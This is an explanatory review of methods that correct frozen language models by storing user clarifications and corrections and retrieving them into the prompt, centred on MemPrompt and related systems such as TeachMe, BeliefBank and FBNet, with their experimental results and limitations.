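# Correcting a frozen language model through its prompt: storing user corrections and retrieving them when they apply

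## What does it mean to edit a model through its input?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers that its developer sets by training and then normally leaves alone. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. When a model makes a mistake, its developer can train it further or alter some of the weights. Users usually can't do either, but they can change the model's input. Some systems do this for them by storing their clarifications and corrections, finding the one that fits a new question, and adding it to the text that the model receives.

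*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a short exchange. A user asks GPT-3 for a word similar to "good". GPT-3 returns "wood" and calls it a homophone, though the two words only rhyme. The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the system saves the explanation. When the user later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the system retrieves the explanation and attaches it to the question, and GPT-3 returns "amazed".

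GPT-3's weights did not change between the two questions, so without the saved sentence the model would be as prone to the old mistake as before. Only the overall system improved, meaning the model, the store and the search that connects them.

### What stays fixed and what changes

A frozen model is a language model whose weights stay fixed while the system around it changes. Its prompt is the text it receives, which usually includes more than the question. Madaan and colleagues begin their prompt with few-shot examples, a handful of solved questions that show the model the form of the task. One example asks for the homophone of "wring" and gives "ring". Several others include a clarification between the question and the answer, so GPT-3 continues a pattern in which the answer agrees with the clarification. These examples are the same for every question, but the saved correction varies,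 and many questions have none.

The researchers had no copy of GPT-3. They sent text to it through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, and received text back. API-only access does not expose the model's weights or internal states, so it rules out methods that need them.

To find the right correction, the system needs a measure of how alike two questions are. The common one starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate, smaller model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two lists a and b:

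cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' lengths. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 1) score 4/5, or 0.8. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. For their word questions, Madaan and colleagues accepted a match only at 0.9 or above, so a question whose best match scored 0.8 would have received no correction.

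Prompt-side editing, also called extrinsic editing, changes a frozen model's behaviour by adding text to its input. The main alternative is weight editing, which changes a model's parameters (its weights) to alter particular answers. Some weight-editing methods locate the layers that matter most for a given fact and then rewrite them, while others train a second network to compute the change. With prompt-side editing, anyone can read, amend or delete a stored sentence, which is hard to do with a changed weight. But the system has to find the sentence again for every question, and the sentence takes up part of the prompt.

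A method can keep a model's weights frozen without editing through the prompt. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts editing methods by whether they modify the original parameters or preserve them. Among those that preserve them, T-Patcher inserts extra trainable neurons into the frozen network, which takes as much access to the inside of the model as rewriting it would, while SERAC passes affected questions to a second model. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), uses "implicit memory" for what the parameters hold and "explicit memory" for what a system keeps outside them and retrieves. In these terms, weight editing modifies implicit memory, and a store of corrections is a kind of explicit memory.

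### Which answers a correction should change

Every correction is meant to change some answers and not others. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose right answer it affects. The clarification about "similar to" shows why the boundary of this set is hard to find. "What word is similar to surprised?" is plainly in scope, since it repeats the wording that caused the trouble. "What is akin to pretty?" is also in scope because the user again wants a synonym, but it is a harder case because it doesn't contain "similar to". "What sounds similar to sighted?" is out of scope even though it contains the phrase. The right answer is "cited", a homophone, and attaching the clarification to this question would make a wrong answer more likely.

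The user never mentioned "akin to" and may not have meant the explanation to reach that far. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, so they define it by example, with lists of questions that the edit should and should not affect.

When an edit states a fact, questions within its scope are more often difficult because they require reasoning than because they are worded differently. Mitchell and colleagues use the edit that the UK prime minister is Boris Johnson, which was true when they wrote. The edit should change the model's answers to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and to whether "Theresa May is the UK PM" is true, although "Boris Johnson" answers neither. They also pair edits with similar questions outside their scope, for instance an edit about the class of the ship USS Lawrence with a question about the USS Sumner. They chose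 these pairs for the high cosine similarity of their embeddings, so a search that relies on cosine similarity alone will tend to fail on these questions.

Two measures follow. Generalisation is how well a correction takes effect on differently worded or new inputs within its scope. Specificity, which many papers call locality, is how well answers outside the scope stay as they were. Yao and colleagues write the ideal as a formula. Let f be the original model, f′ the edited one, and let the edit say that question xₑ should receive answer yₑ. Then

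f′(x) = yₑ if x is in scope, and f′(x) = f(x) if x is out of scope.

Three scores measure how well the edits work. Reliability is the share of edited questions that now receive the new answer, and generality is the same share for rephrasings of those questions. Locality is the share of out-of-scope questions on which the edited and original models give identical output, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as a success.

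A method can do very well on two of these scores and very badly on the third. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned part of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, by continuing its training on a small set of counterfactual statements. The model then gave the new answer to 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.5% of the rephrasings, but only about 1% of its answers outside the scope stayed the same. ROME, a method that also edits weights, scored 99.8% on the edited questions and 86.6% on the rephrasings, and it left all the answers outside the scope unchanged. So changing weights doesn't have to damage unrelated answers, and a score for successful corrections means little without a score for the answers that should not have changed.

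The formula assigns the single answer yₑ to everything in scope, which works for a fact and its paraphrases but not for a clarification. The clarification "with similar meaning" should lead the model to answer "amazed" to one question and something else to the next, and the user who supplies it may not know any of the answers. For clarifications, generalisation therefore has to mean that the model interprets new questions in the intended way.

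### How a memory of corrections differs from a document collection

Adding retrieved text to a prompt is now common. In retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that dates from 2020, a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. A memory of corrections can use the same search software, but its entries come from users and are meant to correct the model's mistakes.

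*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) states the contrast most clearly. Its system, TeachMe, answers questions and shows the statements from which each answer follows. In one example, it answers that a magnet can attract a penny. The user points out that a penny is made of copper, and the system tries again, this time using the premise that a magnet can attract copper. The user marks this premise as false. TeachMe saves "A penny is made of copper" and "A magnet cannot attract copper". When a later question concerns a copper pan, it retrieves the second sentence as context, which helps the model answer correctly. Both sentences come from a user correcting the model's mistakes, not from text written as reference material.

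A correction often has to override what the weights would otherwise produce, whereas a document passage mostly supplies what they lack. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues accordingly say their memory expands and overrides the model's beliefs, meaning the statements the model answers "yes" to. Placing a sentence in the context makes the model more likely to use it but doesn't guarantee that it will. TeachMe therefore also generates some candidate explanations that must begin with a retrieved sentence, and keeps whichever explanation scores best.

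Relevance also means something different here. In ordinary retrieval, a passage is relevant when it helps answer the question, and a search engine can look for shared words or subject matter. But the sentence about "similar to" contains nothing about "surprised". Madaan and colleagues instead compare the new question with earlier questions that the model got wrong. They assume that a fixed model will make similar errors on similar inputs, so those inputs can share a correction. This assumption is reasonable for word puzzles but weaker for their moral questions, where filling in a false time sheet and telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party both fall under the principle of lying to authority but have hardly a word in common.

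The distinction is not sharp, since an organisation could store its corrections with its other documents and search them all together. It matters most when the search retrieves the wrong text. An irrelevant passage adds noise to the prompt, but a correction that does not apply can do more harm, because it is meant to replace the model's own answer, which may have been right.

### Where the idea came from

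The idea is several decades older than GPT-3. Madaan and colleagues credit Roger Schank and Christopher Riesbeck, who studied how people and programs learn from failed expectations in the early 1980s. Riesbeck's *Failure-Driven Reminding for Incremental Learning* (1981) describes ALFRED, a story-understanding program that worked on everyday knowledge of political economics. When one of ALFRED's rules failed, the program stored the failure and its correction in an "exception episode" attached to the rule, without changing the rule itself. If the rule failed again, the program retrieved the episode. It rewrote the rule only when it could group the known exceptions into classes.

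MemPrompt follows the same pattern but retrieves corrections before the model answers, so it can rely only on the resemblance between questions. ALFRED retrieved an old correction after a rule had failed again, which was a clear signal that the correction might be needed. Riesbeck's last step also has a counterpart, since Madaan and colleagues expect developers to use the memory as a buffer between rounds of retraining and to train the next version on what it has collected.

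Teach Your AI (2020) brought user corrections to neural language models. *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind it, gives the example of a model that wrongly denies that a whale has a belly button. The user adds the statement that mammals have belly buttons, and the model combines it with the unstated fact that a whale is a mammal. Talmor and colleagues had trained the model, RoBERTa, on about 31,000 generated examples to combine facts this way, so it was frozen only from the correction onwards. Its accuracy on test questions rose from 65.2% without the relevant statements to 88.8% with them. The gain depended on the knowledge already in the weights. Accuracy was 99.7% where the model also answered the background questions correctly ("Is a whale a mammal?") and 13% where it got all of them wrong. Teach Your AI did not store corrections. Users entered a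 statement and asked the question again, and Talmor and colleagues noted that a system able to retrieve the statement later would fix future mistakes too.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) added a lasting memory, but filled it with the model's own answers. The question-answering model said that a swallow has gills, but said the opposite when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Across 12,525 simple statements about animals and plants, the unaided model scored 69.3 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both rejecting true statements and accepting false ones. Adding relevant earlier answers to the prompt raised the score to 79.5, and a separate program that flipped answers clashing with the rest raised it to 86.6. Stored errors also spread to other answers. With the false statement "A poodle is not a mammal" in its prompt, the model stopped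 accepting that a poodle is a dog, which it had got right unaided.

In another brief trial, Kassner and colleagues let a person correct the bad entries, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. The final F1 score rose by two points beyond what the repaired entries contributed. This small, preliminary result suggested that a memory written by users could help. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) then built such a memory for a model that writes step-by-step plans. The memory stored advice such as "Get in a car before driving", which a separately trained model used to repair the finished plan. MemPrompt dropped the repair model and put the user's words into the prompt.

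### What has to go right

All systems of this kind have the same five requirements. The user must notice that "wood" answers the wrong question and take the trouble to say so. The system must store this correction in a form that a later search can find, and retrieve it when it applies, including for "akin to pretty". The model must follow the correction once it is in the prompt. The system must also avoid applying the correction to questions that it does not fit, such as what sounds similar to "sighted".

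A correction must be given, stored, retrieved and followed, and the losses at each step multiply. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, a correction would take effect in about 66% of the cases where it should. A designer also can't improve every step separately, because lowering the 0.9 retrieval threshold catches more rewordings of an old question but also lets in more questions that only look similar.

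## How does MemPrompt turn a user's clarification into a lasting correction?

In MemPrompt, GPT-3 states how it interpreted each question along with its answer, so the user can correct a misinterpretation without knowing the right answer. For example, someone who asks "What is akin to fast?" may not have a synonym in mind, but can see that a reply beginning "The opposite of fast is" answers a different question. In 2022, methods for collecting feedback typically assumed that users knew the right answer, which Madaan and colleagues found paradoxical because a user who knew it would hardly need the model.

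### What the system stores and when it uses it

In MemPrompt, the user asks a question, x, and GPT-3 responds with u, a phrase stating its understanding of the task, followed by its answer, y. The user's feedback on u is fb. For word questions, u and y form a single sentence. In "the synonym for surrogate is substitute", y is "substitute" and u is the rest. For moral questions, u is a short description of the issue, such as "getting into food fights with people", and y is a verdict that the behaviour is good, okay or bad.

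The memory, M, is a table with one row for each clarification. In each row (x, fb), the key x is the question that GPT-3 misread and the value fb is the user's feedback. The table leaves out GPT-3's wrong answer, so that answer never reappears in a later prompt.

When a new question x arrives, the lookup step compares it with every key in the table and finds the closest one, x\*. The combiner then decides whether to attach that row's feedback, fb\*. For word questions it applies the 0.9 threshold:

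input to GPT-3 = p + x + fb\*, if cos(x, x\*) ≥ 0.9

input to GPT-3 = p + x, otherwise

Here p is the fixed set of worked examples, the plus signs join texts end to end, and the cosine compares the embeddings of the two questions. Apart from this threshold, Madaan and colleagues rely on GPT-3 to use the relevant parts of its input. For moral questions with free-text feedback, they used GUD-IR, a trained retriever that drafts likely feedback for the new question and looks for the stored feedback closest to that draft.

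### How the worked examples make GPT-3 use a clarification

The prompt for lexical questions, which concern a word's meaning, sound or use, has ten examples, two for each of five kinds of question. One example in each pair has only a question and a reply, which Madaan and colleagues write as x → u, y. The other adds a clarification and has the form x, fb → u, y. In one example with a clarification, the question is "What is the opposite of citation?", the clarification is "when I ask for opposite, I want an antonym", and the reply is "the antonym for citation is award".

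The reply repeats the word "antonym" from the clarification, and the other clarified examples work the same way. Madaan and colleagues describe this as setting fb equal to u. A model that continues the pattern will begin its reply by naming the task the user has just named. GPT-3 generates text from left to right, so the answer comes after this corrected phrase and depends on it. A reply that begins "the synonym for pretty is" will most naturally end with a synonym. The examples without clarifications are also necessary, because every question arrives without one while the memory is empty.

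Suppose a user asks "What is akin to fast?" before anyone has made a correction. The lookup finds no row, the combiner passes the question on unchanged, and GPT-3 replies with the opposite of "fast". The user sees from the first half of the reply that it gives an antonym, and writes "I wanted a synonym". The system adds a row with the question as its key and this remark as its value.

Later the same user, or a different one, asks "What is akin to pretty?" The two questions differ by one word, so their embeddings should be close enough to pass the 0.9 threshold. The prompt now ends with the new question followed by "I wanted a synonym", which matches the form of the clarified examples, and GPT-3 can start its reply with "the synonym for pretty is". If the new question had been "What is like pretty?", the similarity might have fallen below 0.9, and the system might have failed again and needed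 a second clarification.

### Experiments with simulated users

Madaan and colleagues tested MemPrompt with a program in place of human users, on questions that already had annotations. When GPT-3 got a question wrong, the program supplied the correct annotation as feedback with a set probability, called the clarification probability, because real users don't comment on every mistake. At 0.5, the program responded to about half of the failures.

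The program had two advantages over a person. It could check GPT-3's replies against reference labels, while the intended users may not know the answer and can judge only by the stated understanding. Its feedback was also always correct and well phrased. The clarification probability accounts for users who stay silent, but it treats their silence as random. Real users would probably miss subtle misreadings more often than obvious ones.

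Madaan and colleagues compared MemPrompt with two simpler systems. NO-MEM is GPT-3 with the worked examples and no memory. GROW-PROMPT adds the most recent memory entries to the prompt, up to the model's limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), without checking whether they suit the question. Its prompts were about three times as expensive. Comparing MemPrompt with GROW-PROMPT shows how much selecting the right entry adds to the benefit of having corrections in the prompt.

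In the lexical word tasks, GPT-3 had to give a synonym, antonym, homophone or definition of a given word, or a sentence containing it. In the scrambling tasks, it had to recover a word after one of five changes to its letters: reversing them, moving some from one end to the other, inserting random symbols, rearranging all but the first and last letters, or rearranging all but the first two and last two.

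| Task | NO-MEM | GROW-PROMPT | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Antonyms | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Homophones | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Example sentences | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Definitions | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| **All lexical questions** | **0.37** | **0.80** | **0.98** |
| Anagrams, first and last letters kept | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Anagrams, first two and last two kept | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
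| Cycled letters | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Inserted symbols | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Reversed words | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| **All scrambling questions** | **0.77** | **0.91** | **0.90** |

On the lexical questions, most of the gain came from having any recent corrections in the prompt, and selecting the right one added another 18 points. On the scrambling questions, selection added nothing overall. GPT-3 already recognised cycled letters and inserted symbols almost every time, which left little to correct, and GROW-PROMPT did better on both kinds of anagram. GROW-PROMPT's one-point overall lead is too small to mean much. Madaan and colleagues ran the word tasks at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's choice of words partly random. On the moral tasks, a temperature of about 0.7 moved accuracy by as much as ten points between runs, so they reduced it to zero there.

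### What the word scores measure

The figures in the table measure GPT-3's stated understanding of the task, not its answers. A score of 0.98 means it named the right task for 98% of the questions. The program checked each statement against a list of accepted phrasings, so "the opposite is" counted as well as "the antonym is". Madaan and colleagues did not score the answers separately, but they report a near-perfect correlation between correct understanding and correct answers.

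Scoring the answers would have been difficult because the reference answers were often poor. For the homophone of "mane", the reference answer is "made" and MemPrompt produced "main". For "kew", the reference answer is "key" and MemPrompt produced "cue". A strict comparison would have marked both of MemPrompt's good answers wrong. Even when MemPrompt understood the question, though, its answer could be wrong. In the same sample of ten questions, it gave "said" as the homophone of "seeder".

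The measure also favours the method. The worked examples lead GPT-3 to repeat the clarification when it states its understanding, and the program checks whether that statement names the right task. Once the system has attached the right clarification, GPT-3 can score a point by copying it. The 0.98 score is therefore good evidence that the lookup found the right clarification and that GPT-3 repeated its wording. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3's answers were right, since that inference relies on the reported correlation alone.

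The lookup was also easy, because the lexical questions reused a small set of wordings. Madaan and colleagues wrote fifteen templates, three for each of the five kinds of question, and inserted different words into them. At a clarification probability of 0.5, a wording has to fail twice on average before the program clarifies it. About thirty failures would therefore cover all fifteen wordings, if each clarification served every later question with the same wording. This helps explain why accuracy rose so much within the first 300 questions. From then on, most "new" questions were old wordings with a new word in them. Under these conditions, the retrieved feedback failed to help in only about 3% of cases.

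### Moral judgments

The moral tasks were a harder test because the situations came from real annotated data rather than templates. In one version, GPT-3 had to place the situation in one of ten categories, such as loyalty, fairness or harm, before giving its verdict, and the feedback was the correct category. In the other, the feedback was a rule of thumb in ordinary language, and Madaan and colleagues chose hard cases by taking the longest 1% of the situations.

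On 1,000 test situations, MemPrompt raised accuracy over GPT-3 without a memory (NO-MEM) from 48.3% to 60.0% with category feedback and from 34.4% to 45.2% with free-text feedback. NO-MEM's free-text score was barely above the roughly 33% expected from choosing at random among good, okay and bad. With category feedback, NO-MEM stopped improving after about 200 questions, while MemPrompt kept improving as its memory filled. Accuracy rose sooner when the clarification probability was higher, but runs with lower probabilities gradually caught up.

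Madaan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between the two kinds of accuracy on these tasks. MemPrompt often described the moral issue correctly but gave the wrong verdict. This is not surprising, because a description such as "This question is about: being honest with your kids" can precede any of the three verdicts, whereas "the synonym for pretty is" leaves few ways to end the sentence. In many of the wrong verdicts, MemPrompt confused "good" with "okay". For example, it called teaching one's child a musical instrument "good" when the reference label was "okay".

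Madaan and colleagues also took a random sample of free-text cases in which the stated understanding did not match the reference, and sorted the errors by cause:

- In about 30%, GPT-3's wording differed from the reference but was acceptable. One man had realised that by "I do" he had only meant "I'll try", and wondered whether his wife deserved to know. GPT-3 described the issue as telling a spouse one's true feelings, and the reference as loving one's partner.
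- In 50%, an unimportant detail had distracted the model. A 20-year-old reported forgetting simple spellings and getting hurt by bumping into things. GPT-3 described this as wanting to kill oneself and gave the verdict "bad", where the reference was about seeking medical attention and the verdict was "good".
- In 18%, the system had retrieved irrelevant feedback. Someone was pleased to find on Instagram that an ex-girlfriend was less pretty than before. The system retrieved feedback about looking at people's social media, and GPT-3 approved. The reference concerned judging people by their appearance, and disapproved.

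Bad retrieval also contributed to three in ten of the distracted cases, so it played a part in about a third of all the errors (18% plus 15%). Because of the first group, exact matching understated how often GPT-3 had identified the issue correctly.

KATE, a method from 2021, chooses worked examples for the prompt that resemble the question. Combining it with MemPrompt, which adds feedback to the question itself, improved results on the moral tasks by about a further 10%.

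### When the stated understanding is wrong about the answer

The stated understanding is text that GPT-3 generates, like the answer, and does not directly show what happens inside the model. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 may state a wrong understanding and still give the right answer, or state the right understanding and give a wrong answer, and that either could mislead the user. They say such cases were rare in their tasks but give no count.

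The MemPrompt paper's examples of GPT-3 failing without a memory include replies in which the model's description of the task doesn't match its answer. Asked what "leper" means, GPT-3 wrongly described the task as "a sentence with leper", but then wrote that a leper is a person with a disease that makes his skin scaly and white, which would serve as a definition. Asked "What is like pneumatic?", it described the task as finding a homophone but answered "hydraulic", which is related to "pneumatic" in meaning and sounds nothing like it. A user who judged only by the task descriptions would have objected to both replies, although the first roughly answered the question.

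An unnecessary correction of this kind does little harm, since the stored remark ("I want a definition") is still true. The opposite case, a correct understanding with a wrong answer, is more serious. GPT-3 made this kind of error when it wrote "the homophone for seeder is said". A user who doesn't know the answer has nothing to object to, and clarifying the task would not have helped, because feedback on understanding can only repair errors that come from misunderstanding.

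### Correcting facts, and learning a user's own words

Madaan and colleagues tried a variant for factual questions in which the user supplies the answer. They tested it on WebQA, a set of short questions such as which language people speak in Canada, with 2,032 in its test set. An expert user compared each of GPT-3's answers with the true one. If GPT-3 was wrong, the system stored the question with its true answer. For each new question, the prompt contained eight fixed examples and the eight most similar questions from the store. Accuracy rose as the store grew, but the user now has to know the answer, which removes the main advantage of the original design.

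It is less obvious why such a store should help with new questions. Near the start of the run, the stored question closest to one about Harper Lee's high school was "what did st augustine do?" Three quarters of the way through, a question about where John Steinbeck went to college retrieved one about where John Mayer did. Mayer's college can't answer the question about Steinbeck, so the stored entry presumably helps by showing the kind of answer the questioner expects and its form. The model still has to supply the fact from its weights.

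A small test by Jia and colleagues found no such benefit. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model, four kinds of memory and checked whether adding the true answers to earlier questions improved its accuracy on unseen ones. Accuracy stayed exactly the same with all four, for example at 38% with standard retrieval and 52% with a memory that revises itself from feedback. They suggest they may have had too little data to see an effect.

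Another use of MemPrompt suits the original design better. Madaan and colleagues simulated a user who mixes English with Hindi or Punjabi, in Roman letters, and asks questions like "foot ka vilom kya hai?" ("what is the opposite of foot?"). GPT-3 misunderstood these at first, and the user explained the phrases in English. GPT-3 then answered later questions with similar wording correctly, and the paper reports large gains. The system matched questions by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. This works when a user repeats a phrase and changes only the word being asked about. The memory in effect becomes a glossary of one user's phrases, with information that GPT-3 could not have worked out from the question alone.

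### Do similar questions bring similar errors?

Madaan and colleagues write their assumption that similar inputs bring similar errors as an equivalence:

xᵢ ~ xⱼ ⇔ fbᵢ ~ fbⱼ

MemPrompt assumes that similar questions need similar feedback, and that questions needing similar feedback resemble each other. The paper's moral data contradict the second assumption. For example, a question about a false time sheet and one about a lie about studying call for the same feedback but share almost no words. In such cases the system fails to retrieve a correction it already has, and the user has to give it again.

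When the first reading fails, the system attaches a correction that does not fit the question. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), which describes a memory of tested corrections for programs that write database queries and code, gives an example. A request for people aged at least 18 leads the model to write "age > 18", which leaves out 18-year-olds, and the system stores the correction "age >= 18". A request for people strictly above 18 looks almost the same, so a similarity threshold could easily let the correction through, even though "age > 18" is right for that request. *COUNTERMEM* therefore stores the conditions for using each correction and trains a separate selector, which can select no memory.

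How far the assumption holds also depends on the task. In *Smarter by the Moment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that retrieves both right and wrong past answers and has a model write a few lines of advice from them. They compared it with retrieving only right answers, using seven models from the Gemini, Llama and Mistral families. The advice helped all seven models on Spider, a set of database questions, and raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 74.8% to 79.7%. On medical diagnosis it helped only three, and Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 61.1% to 50.8%. Chang and colleagues conclude that such advice works best where a model makes systematic, recurring errors. Misreading "akin to" is such an error, though a mistake about a single fact usually isn't.

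### Would current models still need these corrections?

*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024), the main later comparison to include MemPrompt, tested a reduced version of it. Models answered a stream of questions and were told only whether each answer was right or wrong. MemPrompt stored the question, the answer and this verdict, without the model's stated understanding or a user's clarification. Averaged across GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, this version beat the unaided models on six of seven datasets by one to four points, and did about two points worse on the seventh, Python programming. It scored within two points of GROW-PROMPT on all seven, and GROW-PROMPT was ahead on two.

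A simpler rule, storing only the right answers, raised accuracy on medical diagnosis to 70.6% in tests by Wu and colleagues, compared with 54.0% for their version of MemPrompt and 52.9% for the unaided models. Showing the models only their past wrong answers, labelled as wrong, sometimes lowered performance below that of the unaided models. This result does not count against the original MemPrompt, because its memory omits the wrong answer and contains the user's explanation. It suggests that most of MemPrompt's benefit comes from the explanation, since a bare "wrong" gives the model little information. Wu and colleagues left natural-language feedback to later research.

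Neither Wu and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues included the word puzzles or the moral judgments, so their results don't allow a comparison of newer models' error rates on these tasks with GPT-3's. A leading model of 2026 is unlikely to take "akin to fast" as a request for an antonym. But some of GPT-3's errors came from unclear questions. When asked for "a sentence that can be used to define" the word "wassail", GPT-3 replied with a sentence containing the word, which Madaan and colleagues counted as a misunderstanding. Few people would guess that "Make something with pot" was a request for an example sentence. Even a more capable model would have to ask, guess or remember what the user meant when the words don't express it.

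Recent experiments with stronger models also concern information that the model could not have had. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested frozen models as customer-service agents for a simulated bank. The agents could search about 700 policy documents, and each agent attempted 97 tasks four times. After a failure, the system showed the agent the correct sequence of actions, and the agent wrote a rule to store in memory. With these rules, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 39.7% of its attempts, up from 24.8% without a memory. However, the tasks were the same in every round, so a rule could help just by recording how to do that task. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

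*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro improved when they saved feedback on their work in files and reread it before later tasks. The feedback came from a judge applying a marking scheme. After two rounds, the models did at least as well as when they criticised and revised each answer, which costs more per task. Other memory systems have used feedback less well. In *MemoryBench* (2025), which tests such systems with simulated users, a model with no memory outperformed all of them on one type of task.

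## What else can users correct, and do new cases benefit?

A clarification helps only when the model has misread the question. A model can understand the question and still write a plan with its steps in the wrong order, answer from a false belief, or produce an accurate summary in a style the user dislikes. Researchers have built memories that store corrections for all of these problems. Most of their tests simulate the user by taking feedback from reference answers or having a second model write it.

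### Advice about a finished plan

FBNet, a system by Tandon and colleagues, repairs plans written by a frozen model called proScript. Given a goal such as seeing an alligator, proScript writes a list of steps, with links showing which steps must come before others. The alligator plan was faulty because its links allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car to happen in either order. FBNet stores the faulty plan as the key and the user's advice as the value. When a later plan closely resembles a stored one, a second model, the corrector, receives the new plan with the old advice and generates one edit, such as adding, removing or reordering a step. An ordinary program then applies the edit.

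Users phrase the advice in general terms ("good plans shouldn't include redundant steps") so that it can apply to several plans. The corrector has to be trained to work out which step the advice concerns. Tandon and colleagues collected 1,542 examples from crowdworkers, each with a plan, a piece of advice and the correct edit. They asked the workers to explain each error as they would to a five-year-old. They trained the corrector on 843 of these examples and tested it on 545.

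On the test plans, the corrector produced exactly the reference edit 38% of the time when it received the advice written for that plan, compared with 3.5% for a corrector trained without advice. Exact matching counts some good edits as failures. For a plan that involved taking a blanket out of a car, the reference edit inserted "open the back door of the car" and FBNet inserted "open car door". In a sample of 50 failures, about half were acceptable rewordings or equally good repairs, so Tandon and colleagues estimate that roughly 70% of the edits were right. The corrector did best at fixing wrong steps (63%) and worst at supplying missing ones (under 3%), where it must write the new step and any difference in wording counts as a failure.

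The wording of the advice also mattered. When a plan came with several versions of advice that called for the same repair, FBNet produced identical edits only about 60% of the time. For a plan that involved reading to a child, one worker wrote that a person must choose a book before opening it, and FBNet inserted a step for choosing a book. Another wrote that nobody can open something they aren't holding, and FBNet inserted a step for taking the book out of a bag.

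To test wrong feedback, Tandon and colleagues gave the corrector advice from a plan with similar wording but a different error. Its exact-match score fell to 3%. They conclude that no advice is better than misleading advice, but the score without advice was 3.5%, and the difference is too small to establish that. The score also doesn't show whether the corrector ignored the bad advice or followed it and damaged the plan, since in either case its output would match the reference edit about as rarely as it would with no advice.

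The corrector always received its advice directly in these tests, so the figures don't measure recall from memory. To test recall, Tandon and colleagues took 72 test plans and altered them so that the same edit would still apply. In about a fifth, they swapped a word for a near-synonym, such as "carton" for "box". In the rest, they changed the situation to an analogous one, such as from lifting blinds to opening an oven door. They mixed the altered plans with the test set and ran FBNet on the plans in sequence as its memory filled. Exact match on the altered plans was 6.9% without feedback, 16.7% with recalled advice and 22.2% with the right advice supplied directly.

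The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 7 points from recalled advice, but its detailed results show almost 10. The three scores correspond to about 5, 12 and 16 of the 72 plans, so recall repaired seven more plans. This is weak evidence that new cases benefit, because the sample is small and Tandon and colleagues built each altered plan to need the same repair as one already in the stream. Crowdworkers wrote the advice beforehand and never used the running system.

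### Facts that override a false belief

TeachMe stores facts instead of advice. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "A magnet can attract a penny", and a trained model generates explanations, each made up of premises from which the statement should follow. When the memory search returns five sentences, the model generates six explanations for each possible answer, one starting from each sentence and one without a given starting sentence. The system then asks the model a yes-or-no question about each premise and discards an explanation if the model rejects any of its premises. It chooses the answer with the best-scoring explanation.

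The exchange about the magnet and the penny shows why users need to see the premises. After the first correction, TeachMe dropped its false premise that a penny is made of magnetic metal, but it repeated its wrong answer because its new explanation relied on a second false premise, that a magnet can attract copper. A user who saw only the answers would have concluded that the correction had failed. The sentence that TeachMe saved about copper also settled the later question about a pan, while the one about pennies helps only with pennies.

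Unlike a clarification, this kind of teaching requires a user who already knows the right answer. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues simulated such a user on OBQA and QuaRTz, two sets of multiple-choice questions that usually require combining facts. Each question comes with a reference explanation, in which crowdworkers had marked the most important fact. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the simulated user added that fact to the memory. Accuracy on unseen test questions then rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. Adding the key facts for every training question, not just the ones TeachMe missed, would have raised accuracy by only about one more point.

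The gains are smaller when compared with the same model answering directly, without generating an explanation. That model scored 75.2% and 74.1%, and the taught system was ahead by 1.8 points on each set. The test questions were new, but many relied on facts that the training questions also used. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues re-split the QuaRTz questions to create this overlap, which they consider necessary for a meaningful test. The results therefore show that a stored fact can help with a different question that depends on it, but not that the system reasons better about topics nobody has taught it.

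Feedback turned 74 of the 500 OBQA answers from wrong to right. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues checked a random 50 of these and sorted them by the fact that the winning explanation used:

- In 28%, it was the key fact from the reference explanation.
- In another 28%, it was a different but relevant fact.
- In 20%, it was a remotely related fact that the system had forced the model to start from.
- In 24%, it was a spurious fact that shared words with the question, which the model joined to the right answer by an incoherent argument.

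So about a quarter of the gains were luck, and luck can also make a right answer wrong. That seems to have happened often. The rise from 72.6% to 77.0% is a net gain of 22 questions, so if 74 answers became right, about 52 must have become wrong.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also ran one of the few studies in which people taught such a system, using eight members of their own institute. They chose 31 OBQA questions that rested on five key facts and were difficult for TeachMe. Participants corrected it on five of the questions, one for each fact, and the other 26 served as a hidden test set. Sessions averaged 19 minutes, with 2.7 corrections per question. TeachMe's accuracy on the hidden questions then rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight participants, 41 answers became right and 7 became wrong.

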